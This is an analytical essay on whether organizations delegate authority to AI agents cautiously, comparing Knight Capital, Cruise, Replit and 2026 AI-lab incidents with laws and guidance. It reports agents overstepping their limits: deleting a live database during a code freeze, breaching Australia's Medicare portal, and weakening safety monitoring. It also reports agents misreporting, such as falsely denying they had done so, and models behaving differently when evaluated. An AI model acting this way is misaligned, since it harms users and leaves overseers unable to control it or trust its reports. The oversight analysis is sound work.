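| Question | Chan and colleagues | Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does oversight catch errors? | Look back at how effective it was | Plant flaws and count how many get through |
| What may agents do? | List their permissions | Measure the computing power and systems they may use |
| Who makes the major decisions? | Track the use of AI in high-stakes decisions | List the decisions reserved for people and test their judgment |
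| Do agents break the limits? | Count cases in which AI subverts controls | Describe cases in which an agent made a reserved decision |

A review of past mistakes covers real ones made in ordinary work, but it leaves out those that nobody has found. A company could estimate how many it misses with seeded-flaw tests, in which it plants known flaws and counts how many are caught.

Chan and colleagues would also track how researchers spend their time, which would help show whether people who no longer write code are using the time to check agents' work or to start more projects. Pistillo and colleagues don't propose an equivalent measure. Fewer hours of checking wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign, though, since agents that make fewer errors may need less checking.

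Handing review to AI could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and an AI monitor can read far more of them than people could. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would rarely accept. People could therefore spend fewer hours on review while the company catches more problems. Chan and colleagues recommend looking at several measures together. They would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were increasing.

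### What companies have to report

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

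SB 53 comes closest to addressing delegation in its rules on internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. These documents could describe what agents are allowed to decide, but the law doesn't require companies to report the share of work that agents lead, how much of it people review, or which decisions are reserved for people. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that current laws largely don't require specific information about Handoff.

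Incident reports can't fill this gap, because a company could hand all its code review to agents without causing an incident. Regulators might learn about the change only after something had gone wrong.

Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard for reporting delegation, with government or independent assessors checking the figures. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. This requirement would make companies easier to compare, but it would cover only one of the measures in Apollo's paper.

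Outside assessors also need enough access to check what companies report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence but could redact it from the published report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers cannot check most of the basis for METR's conclusions. The assessment was also supposed to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that part was dropped midway, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

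Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI is also working with outside evaluators, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot. Apollo said the change might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

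## How do institutions normally extend trust to automation, and have they done so with agents?

The normal-technology thesis predicts that institutions will hand authority to AI agents about as cautiously as they handed it to earlier automation. To test this, we need to know how cautious they were then. Share-trading software and driverless cars are good comparisons because both can do serious damage within seconds, and regulators have published records of what happened after each failed.

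### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, after a faulty update, SMARS sent millions of unintended orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how this happened.

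SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop trading once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

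When the market opened on August 1, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders when it should have stopped. SMARS made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, in response to 212 small customer orders.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the position limits, raise an alarm or stop any orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

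Knight had people on the loop, who could watch and intervene. It had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions were collecting, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for any person to react, though software could have.

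If an error costs *r* dollars a second and people take *T* seconds to notice it and stop the system, the loss is roughly *rT*. Knight Capital lost an average of about $170,000 a second for 2,700 seconds. A faster system has a higher *r*, so its supervisors must respond faster to keep the loss the same. A limit that the software enforces holds the loss near a fixed amount at any speed.

### The US market-access rule

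Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct market access to have controls that reject orders before they reach an exchange if they would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes, for example because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order.

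The broker must also restrict trading systems to people it has authorized and make sure its surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Under the rule, regulators let software make thousands of trades without a person approving each one, provided that other software can stop it. So a fall in the share of agents' actions that people approve is a departure from normal caution only if nothing else limits the damage.

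The limits have to apply to totals as well as to single actions. Suppose a company lets an agent delete up to 500 customer records per command. The agent can delete 50,000 records in 100 commands without breaking the limit. A daily limit of 1,000 records would stop it after two commands of that size.

The broker must also keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it stays responsible for those checks. A company that relies on Claude Code's default rules to limit an agent wouldn't meet this standard, because Anthropic writes those rules and can change them in an update.

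Knight broke this rule in several ways. Its compliance staff had listed existing controls without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and hadn't noticed the difference.

Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a system after a weekend exercise. On Monday morning the system used that data to quote prices in the real market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticized Knight for making changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

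The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of what Knight lost on the trades, in its first enforcement of the rule. It also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

Other firms still did not fully comply. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes some firms that set unreasonable capital limits and others that relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding how they worked.

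In trading, some formal safeguards came after firms had handed authority to automated systems. Knight had stopped using Power Peg seven years before the SEC adopted the rule, so firms were sending orders automatically long before regulators required these limits.

### How California reduced Cruise's permissions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it. The state can therefore grant a company one permit and refuse the next. It can also withdraw later permits and leave earlier ones in place, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

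Cruise had a permit for 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). In August, after one of them hit a fire truck, the DMV cut the number in half. On October 2, a collision involving a Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment.

The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The California DMV wrote in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had met the agency's requirements. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so it could keep collecting evidence under closer supervision.

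| Period in 2023 | What Cruise could do in San Francisco |
|---|---|
| Until August | Run up to 300 driverless cars |
| August to October 24 | Run about half as many |
| From October 24 | Test only with a safety driver |

The DMV gave four legal grounds. One was that the cars weren't safe for the public, two concerned unreasonable or urgent risk, and the fourth was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A company could therefore lose its permit for misleading the regulator as well as for crashing.

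This system also had a weakness, since the DMV partly depended on Cruise to describe what its cars had done. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reports that the DMV complained Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the October 2 collision. Cruise's driverless permits stayed in force for 22 days after the collision.

Narayanan and Kapoor use Cruise as evidence that unsafe automation is bad business. But it was bad business for Cruise because a regulator withdrew the permit the company needed to operate. Social media feeds, which they give as a counterexample, needed no permit. The Cruise case is therefore better evidence of what licensing can do than of how companies behave without it.

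### Five signs of normal caution

Automated trading and driving suggest five things to look for when an organization gives a machine more authority. Neither case shows all five clearly, and each safeguard had weaknesses.

| Sign | Trading software | Driverless cars | Where practice fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope first | Knight installed its update on a few servers at a time | Separate permits for testing with and without a driver | Nobody at Knight checked each stage |
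| Evidence before expansion | Annual review of the controls | The DMV decides whether to grant or restore a permit | Knight's reviews didn't consider a SMARS malfunction |
| A named person is responsible | The chief executive certifies the controls | The company holding the permit answers to the DMV | Knight's chief executive signed the wrong wording |
| Limits on loss | Software rejects orders past a preset total | A maximum number of cars | Knight hadn't connected its limits to its orders |
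| Authority withdrawn after failure | Software refuses further orders at the limit | The DMV cut the fleet, then suspended the permits | The DMV didn't get the full details of the collision |

These signs can be checked against dated records. For example, a hospital that lets an agent reschedule appointments without asking should be able to show that the agent first handled a small number of routine appointments and that somebody measured its mistakes before giving it more. The hospital should also be able to name the manager responsible, state how many appointments the agent can move before software stops it, and show what happened to the agent's permissions after its last serious mistake.

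The normal-technology thesis predicts that most organizations could produce these records, with evidence dated before each expansion of the agent's authority. The bottleneck argument predicts that many would have expanded that authority first and looked for evidence later, if at all. One missing record wouldn't settle which prediction is right, because Knight and Cruise would also have failed parts of this test. The fifth sign is especially informative because an organization under competitive pressure has the most reason to skip it. Taking authority back from an agent means giving up speed the organization has already gained.

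### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal rule on supervising AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how independently it acts. An agent that rejects job applicants would be covered, while a coding agent that fixes bugs in a photo app generally would not, even if it ran for days without supervision.

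The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people assigned to supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that supervisors have the power to intervene, but doesn't require them to use it. A recruiter could have an override button and training on automation bias, and still approve every rejection the agent proposed. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so it treats this recruiter the same as one who reads each application.

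Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. A second reviewer helps, but two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two people who each caught errors at that rate, working independently, would together catch only about 25%.

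None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act first. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before that deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
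|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready. It leaves organizations free to expand agents' authority for another year or more before Article 14 applies. The same amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now support the development of AI literacy among the people who operate their systems, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

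### Guidance from five countries' security agencies

The closest match to the five signs is guidance published jointly in May 2026 by cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends starting agents with limited access and expanding it in phases. It also recommends that organizations evaluate agents continuously and use the results to decide when to expand the agents' scope and when to "roll back autonomy and access in response to failures". Organizations are also advised to write down who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

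The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent takes them. The people who design or operate the agent, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their behavior. These recommendations resemble the broker's exclusive control over its own limits, since both are meant to prevent whoever benefits from an exception from granting it.

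The guidance also proposes rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. Like the trading limits, these rules would take away permissions before a person has worked out what went wrong.

The agencies are less strict about moderate-stakes actions, which they would let other agents approve. An organization could follow the guidance and still have people approve only a small share of its agents' actions. Unlike the California DMV's permits, the guidance only makes recommendations, so an organization that ignores it doesn't lose permission to run agents.

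### What "earned" autonomy would take

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a companion report on agents, which states most directly that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". The report lists human oversight as one of ten principles and says an organization can relax its approval requirements if an agent proves reliable. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

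The report accepts that people can't approve every step as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends combining approval at defined points with monitoring, batch reviews of actions, and oversight by AI. It cites Singapore's framework for agents, which suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and any action the user has reserved for approval.

It also calls for controls that can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and that the agent can't tamper with. It describes an IBM framework that responds gradually, first slowing down the agent's tool calls, then isolating sensitive resources, and shutting the agent down only in critical cases. Similarly, the DMV halved Cruise's fleet before it suspended the company's permits.

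The report doesn't set a standard for how much evidence an agent needs. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an agent completes *n* independent actions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean actions, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten serious errors a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 clean actions.

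This calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any error. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*nc*). With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 30,000 actions without a detected error would show only that the error rate is below about one in 1,400. To support the one-in-10,000 claim, the company would need about 220,000 actions without a detected error. An organization that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't know how much autonomy an agent's record justifies. A new model may also behave differently, and the company would then have to collect much of this evidence again.

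The report also leaves it to developers and the organizations using their agents to judge the evidence, and doesn't require an outside body to do so. Under California's permit system, by contrast, Cruise couldn't decide for itself that its cars were ready to return.

| Sign | Article 14 | Five-country guidance | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope first | Not addressed | Phased deployment with limited access | Least privilege |
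| Evidence before expansion | Not addressed | Evaluation results guide expansion | Performance data guide relaxed approval |
| A named person is responsible | People assigned to oversee the system | Written accountability and risk ownership | Duties divided between developers and users |
| Limits on loss | A way to stop the system safely | Restricted access and resources, approval for high-impact actions | Tamper-proof ways to stop and reverse actions |
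| Authority withdrawn after failure | Supervisors can override or stop the system | Roll back autonomy and access | Responses that range from slowing to shutdown |
| Legally binding | From December 2027 at the earliest | No | No |

Bengio and colleagues conclude that governance "lags behind how autonomy is granted and adjusted in agentic systems". Trading followed a similar pattern, with the rule arriving years after the automation. They also report that doubts about agents' reliability and security now hinder adoption, which supports the normal-technology thesis. Organizations that can't judge an agent's risks may be cautious even when no law requires it.

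### Replit's deleted database

How organizations respond when an agent fails is better evidence than their recommendations. In July 2025, the coding agent from Replit, whose users build apps by describing them, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live product. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored.

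The damage was limited because the app was a demo and had a backup, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, although Lemkin said he had lost around 100 hours of work. The failure was possible partly because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) adds that Replit improved its system for restoring data and was developing a planning-only mode, in which people could discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

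Separating the databases restricted the agent the most. It protects even users who never change a setting, whereas planning-only mode protects users only when they choose it. The separation also lasted at least four months, since Replit's documentation covering changes made in December 2025 still describes the two databases as separate.

Replit's response is a reasonably good example of normal caution after a failure. The company acted quickly, restricted the agent's access for all users, and kept the restriction. The fix was also broader than Knight's response to its test-data error, because it applied to any command that a development agent might run against live data. But separating test data from live data is an ordinary precaution in software development, so Replit should have had this limit from the start. Replit's documentation also warns that users can still lose data when they publish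 an update that changes the live database.

Replit restricted where its agent's actions could have effects without having to reduce how independently it worked. The agent could still write code without approval, so a measure based only on human approvals would have missed the change.

### The Medicare breach and the weakened monitoring

In 2026, more serious incidents involved the AI companies' own agents. Pistillo and colleagues write that all the leading AI companies had incidents of "bounded" loss of control, which could do great damage but which people can still contain. All of these incidents began with agents the companies were using internally, and some of the agents had tried to hack government websites or other companies.

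In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The California DMV complained that it hadn't received the full details of a Cruise collision, but it knew enough to act within 22 days. By contrast, the Australian government couldn't respond for at least two months. It also had no permit to suspend, because OpenAI hadn't needed one from Australia to run the agent. The government was still planning its response in November, five months after the breach.

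It is unclear what OpenAI itself restricted after the breach, or for how long. The most relevant facts would be which networks and credentials its agents could use before and after June, who approved the change, and the conditions for lifting it. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it took authority away from its agents or only fixed the specific fault, as Knight did in 2011.

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but acknowledged it had no satisfying explanation.

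These cases matter for the five-country guidance because an agent that can weaken its own monitoring has authority over one of the controls meant to limit it. A clean record is also weaker evidence that an agent has earned autonomy if the agent could have interfered with the system that produced the record. The cautious response would be to remove the agents' access to the monitoring system until OpenAI could explain their behavior, much as the DMV kept Cruise's driverless permits suspended until it was satisfied. Here too, it is unclear what OpenAI restricted and for how long.

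OpenAI disclosed the problem and admitted that it couldn't explain it. That made it more open than Cruise, whose permits the DMV suspended partly for misrepresenting safety information. But OpenAI chose when to disclose, and the disclosure doesn't limit what the agents can do next.

### Who takes authority back, and for how long

The incidents didn't lead to a general halt. In November, agents in OpenAI's research organization still put in far more working time than people. A halt wasn't necessarily the right response, since the DMV let Cruise continue with safety drivers. However, the total amount of agent work doesn't show whether OpenAI supervised the agents more closely after the incidents.

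Some restrictions on agents are brief. Claude Code, for example, suspends automatic approval after repeated blocks, but only until the user approves one action. This may be sensible for ordinary coding, where most blocked actions are minor or false alarms. It would be a poor response to a serious failure, because the user may approve the next command without reading it, and nobody is required to find out what went wrong.

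| Case | Who restricted the machine | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | The state regulator | Until Cruise met the DMV's requirements |
| Replit, 2025 | The vendor, for all users | At least four months |
| Claude Code after repeated blocks | The vendor's software | Until the user approves one action |
| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

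Three public incidents are too few to show how organizations usually respond, and they are also a skewed sample. A bank that removed an agent's payment access after a near miss would be showing the caution that the normal-technology thesis predicts, but it would have no reason to announce the change. A bank that did nothing after a near miss would have even less reason to disclose that.

Replit also had a stronger incentive to restrict its agent than a company using agents internally would have. Lemkin complained publicly, other customers could see that their data was at risk, and a competitor could offer them a safer product. When a company's internal agent damages someone else's system, the victim may not know whom to blame, and the company's customers may never hear about it. This fits the earlier expectation that an orderly handover is most likely where failures are visible and it is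 clear who is responsible.

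## Which trends would show delegation outrunning caution?

Delegation would be outrunning caution if agents' authority grew faster than people's ability to catch and undo agents' errors. Agents will probably take more actions without approval next year than this year, but that alone wouldn't show that people had become careless. If agents become more reliable, people should give them more authority, just as a firm may give a new bookkeeper no authority over payments in the first month and a good deal after two years of accurate work.

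### A formula for missed harm

The comparison can be written as a formula:

missed harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *D*

Here *N* is the number of actions agents take and *p* is the chance that an action is harmful. The catch rate *c* is the share of harmful actions that a person or an automated reviewer stops. *D* is the average damage from a harmful action that gets through, after people have undone what they can.

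Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers stop 60 of the 100 harmful actions, and each of the other 40 costs $500, for a total of $20,000 a month. If the agents then take twice as many actions, reviewers must stop 80% of the harmful ones to keep the total at $20,000. If they still stop only 60%, it doubles to $40,000.

Approving actions one by one is one way to limit missed harm. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, examines three others. Steering, which means setting an agent's task and permissions before it starts, lowers *p*. Monitoring an agent in real time raises *c*. Auditing its work afterwards can reduce *D* if someone finds the mistake in time to fix it. A company that drops approval prompts may therefore keep missed harm steady by tightening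 permissions or keeping better backups.

The formula is useful even when nobody knows the exact values, because missed harm only has to be compared with its own earlier level. If agents take three times as many actions, each half as likely to be harmful, and reviewers miss half as large a share of the harmful ones, missed harm falls by a quarter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a "capability–control gap", which is what AI can do minus society's capacity to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap can't be calculated.

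### How many more actions could auto mode allow?

Anthropic's paid testers missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 116. At the miss rates in that test, agents under auto mode could take about 7.8 times as many actions as agents under human approval before the same number of harmful ones got through.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. That doesn't necessarily mean it takes nine times as many actions, so the increase can't be compared directly with the 7.8-fold drop in missed harm per action. A developer whose agent used to stop every two minutes and now stops every 18 may still run it for four hours a day. The 25% rise in pull requests among business customers who use auto mode is a better clue to the number of actions. If their agents' actions grew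 by the same proportion, missed harm would still be about a sixth of its previous level.

That calculation assumes, among other things, that every dangerous command reaches a reviewer. This was true in the experiment, but in real work many never do. If only half of harmful actions reach a reviewer, human approval misses 93% of them overall and auto mode misses 56%. The number of actions could then grow only 1.7-fold. Auto mode should do somewhat better in practice, because it also checks commands that users' broad standing rules used to let through.

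The catch rate may also be lower for other kinds of harm. Auto mode missed 17% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. If people missed such cases at the testers' rate, the number of actions could grow about fivefold before auto mode missed as many cases as people would have at the original volume. A small fall in the catch rate matters more when a reviewer is good. If auto mode's rate fell from 89% to 78%, it would miss twice as many dangerous commands. The same 11-point fall from the testers' 13.6% would raise their misses by only about 13%.

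The damage from each missed action can also grow. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have stopped AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Missing one action like that could do more harm than missing hundreds of small ones. If longer unattended work made the average miss ten times as damaging, the total harm from missed actions would be higher than under human approval, even if the agents took no more actions.

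The formula also gives only an average, so it doesn't show whether losses occur one at a time or all at once. When a single classifier approves commands for a thousand people, it makes the same mistake for all of them, whereas people approving their own commands would make different mistakes. An attacker who finds a command the classifier wrongly allows could use it against many users before the vendor fixes the flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated in this way when institutions depend on shared models.

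### Eight indicators

No company appears to publish all four terms of the formula, so outsiders need trends that give indirect evidence about each term. The table lists eight such trends, each with an innocent explanation and the data that would help rule that explanation out.

| Worrying trend | Innocent explanation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| More irreversible actions go ahead without a person's consent | Most of the new ones are trivial, such as routine emails | Logs of each action's reversibility and of who or what allowed it |
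| Reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors in seeded-flaw tests | The testers planted harder errors | Repeated tests with the same mix of errors |
| Teams merge more agent-written code into critical systems without human review | The changes are small and the automated tests are thorough | Merge records for a fixed list of systems, including later reversals |
| Standing spending limits rise without loss figures to justify them | Prices or order sizes rose | Limits under active mandates, with disputes and reversals by value |
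| Permissions are as loose after a serious incident as before it | The company fixed the fault another way, as Replit did by separating its databases | Dated permission settings and a record of each incident |
| Agents make more of the decisions that a company reserves for people | The company became better at noticing, or reserved more decisions | The dated list of reserved decisions and every known breach |
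| People take longer to stop and undo harmful actions | Software now handles the easy cases, so people see only hard ones | Times of the action, the alert, the stop and the repair |
| Staff can no longer overrule an agent, replace it or work without it | They depend on it as they depend on electricity | Regular drills with the agent switched off |

For irreversible actions, the number taken without human approval matters as well as the share. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 irreversible actions in one year and people approve 900 of them. The next year, the agents take 5,000 and people approve 4,000. The approved share falls only from 90% to 80%, and people approve over four times as many actions, but the number taken without approval rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

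Seeded-flaw tests have to be large to detect a decline. If an automated reviewer's catch rate falls from 89% to 84%, its misses rise by about 45%. A company that plants 100 errors a year to test the reviewer couldn't distinguish that fall from chance, while one that plants 1,000 probably could.

A company can use loss figures to judge whether a higher spending limit is reasonable. Suppose it raises each agent's monthly limit from $1,000 to $10,000 after the share of spending lost to mistakes falls from 2% to 0.5%. An agent that spends its full limit will lose about $50 a month instead of $20. The company may accept that because it loses less per dollar spent. If it hadn't recorded losses, it couldn't have made this comparison before raising the limit.

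One worsening trend could easily have an innocent explanation, but several at once would be harder to explain away because each would need a largely separate explanation. The most worrying combination would be more irreversible actions without consent, lower catch rates and slower repairs. That would mean agents were taking more dangerous actions, reviewers were missing a larger share of them, and each miss was doing more damage.

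### How each side would read the trends

Neither side has explained how it would interpret these particular trends, but their published arguments suggest where they would differ.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the risks of automating larger tasks from end to end will "act as a natural check against ceding too much control". On this view, the indicators might worsen for a while and then improve as losses mount. Narayanan believes this has started. In the July 2026 keynote published in AI as Normal Technology, he says many companies that hastily automated business processes with agents are recognizing the costs and even legal liabilities. He gives no figure, but such a retreat should appear in the records as tighter permissions after incidents. If companies kept loosening permissions even though they bore the losses from the resulting mistakes,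 that would count strongly against the normal-technology thesis.

The thesis predicts something different where outsiders bear the losses. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes races to the bottom on safety in American steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and argues that they end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore read worsening indicators in such an industry as an ordinary market failure that regulators should correct. That reading may be right, but it is hard to prove wrong unless they say in advance how long the correction should take.

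AI Futures Project would pay less attention to averages across the economy because it thinks adoption matters most in the AI companies, the government and the military. The group would have reason for alarm if every indicator worsened at AI companies, even if they all held steady at banks and hospitals. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI, so the two sides could reach opposite conclusions partly because they were looking at different organizations.

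High catch rates would also reassure AI Futures Project less. It expects methods such as monitoring to work best early on, while AI is close to human level and people can still control it. A more capable agent might learn to hide harmful actions from its reviewers, so a high catch rate today may be weak evidence about later systems. The group wouldn't find a slow, smooth trend comforting either, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is "gradual and continuous" but not something you would want to ski down.

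Both sides would be alarmed if agents took control of critical systems. Their joint essay in Asterisk gives data centers, nuclear weapons, tech companies and government decision-making as examples of what current AIs should not control autonomously.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important decisions to AIs once someone has rigorously shown that they are aligned or adequately controlled, but that this is still far off. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan argues that AI owning and running companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic governance even if the AI were aligned. Strong enough evidence of safety might therefore persuade people who expect AI to transform the world, but not Narayanan.

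The Asterisk essay ends by calling for metrics that would show which of the two futures is approaching, and its authors said they were working on some. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology that they planned to turn HAL, their system for evaluating agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents had become capable enough to have transformative effects in a given field. They consider this capability necessary but not always sufficient for those effects. Data on delegation would help by showing what people then allowed the agents to do.

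### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of decisions even if reviewers missed less harm every year. Suppose a city council lets an agent draft its budget. The drafts contain fewer mistakes each year, so councillors change less and less. The council still votes on every budget and reviewers catch every error, but after ten years nobody on the council or its staff knows enough to write an alternative.

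Gradual disempowerment is the idea that humanity could lose its influence through many such steps rather than in a single disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, their own ability to shape events erodes, and they lose any realistic way to get it back. They stress that delegation alone doesn't establish this outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely the full sequence is.

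Some early steps are plausible without any dramatic change in AI. In his keynote in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan warns that people who treat agents as black boxes will gradually give up control. He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which someone uses AI for a task they haven't mastered and then loses what little skill they had. If reviewers lose their skills like this, the catch rate in the formula will fall, perhaps years after the organization handed over the work.

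Dependence by itself isn't a sign of disempowerment. Most factories can't run without electricity, but people still decide what the factories make. The council should worry if it can no longer change the agent's priorities, switch to a different agent, or manage without one long enough to find a replacement. It could check each year by having its staff draft part of the budget without the agent.

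### Figures that mislead

If regulators or investors rely on an indicator, companies will have a reason to improve the figure without improving oversight. A company could reduce breaches by removing decisions from its reserved list, or raise its catch rate by planting easier errors. It could also relabel irreversible actions as reversible. Publishing the definitions before collecting the data, and recalculating old figures whenever a definition changes, would make these tricks harder.

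A company that counts only human interventions during a run could also make its agents look more independent by putting more guidance into the prompt. Google said its agents needed only a single prompt to build an operating system, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long.

Automated reviewers create another problem for seeded-flaw tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior. An automated reviewer might therefore check a planted error more carefully than a real one.

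Even accurate figures can change because the mix of people using agents changes. Suppose hospitals approve 90% of their agents' irreversible actions and hobbyists approve 10%. If each group accounts for half of these actions, people approve 50% overall. If hobbyists' share grows to nine tenths, the overall figure falls to 18%, although neither group has become less careful.

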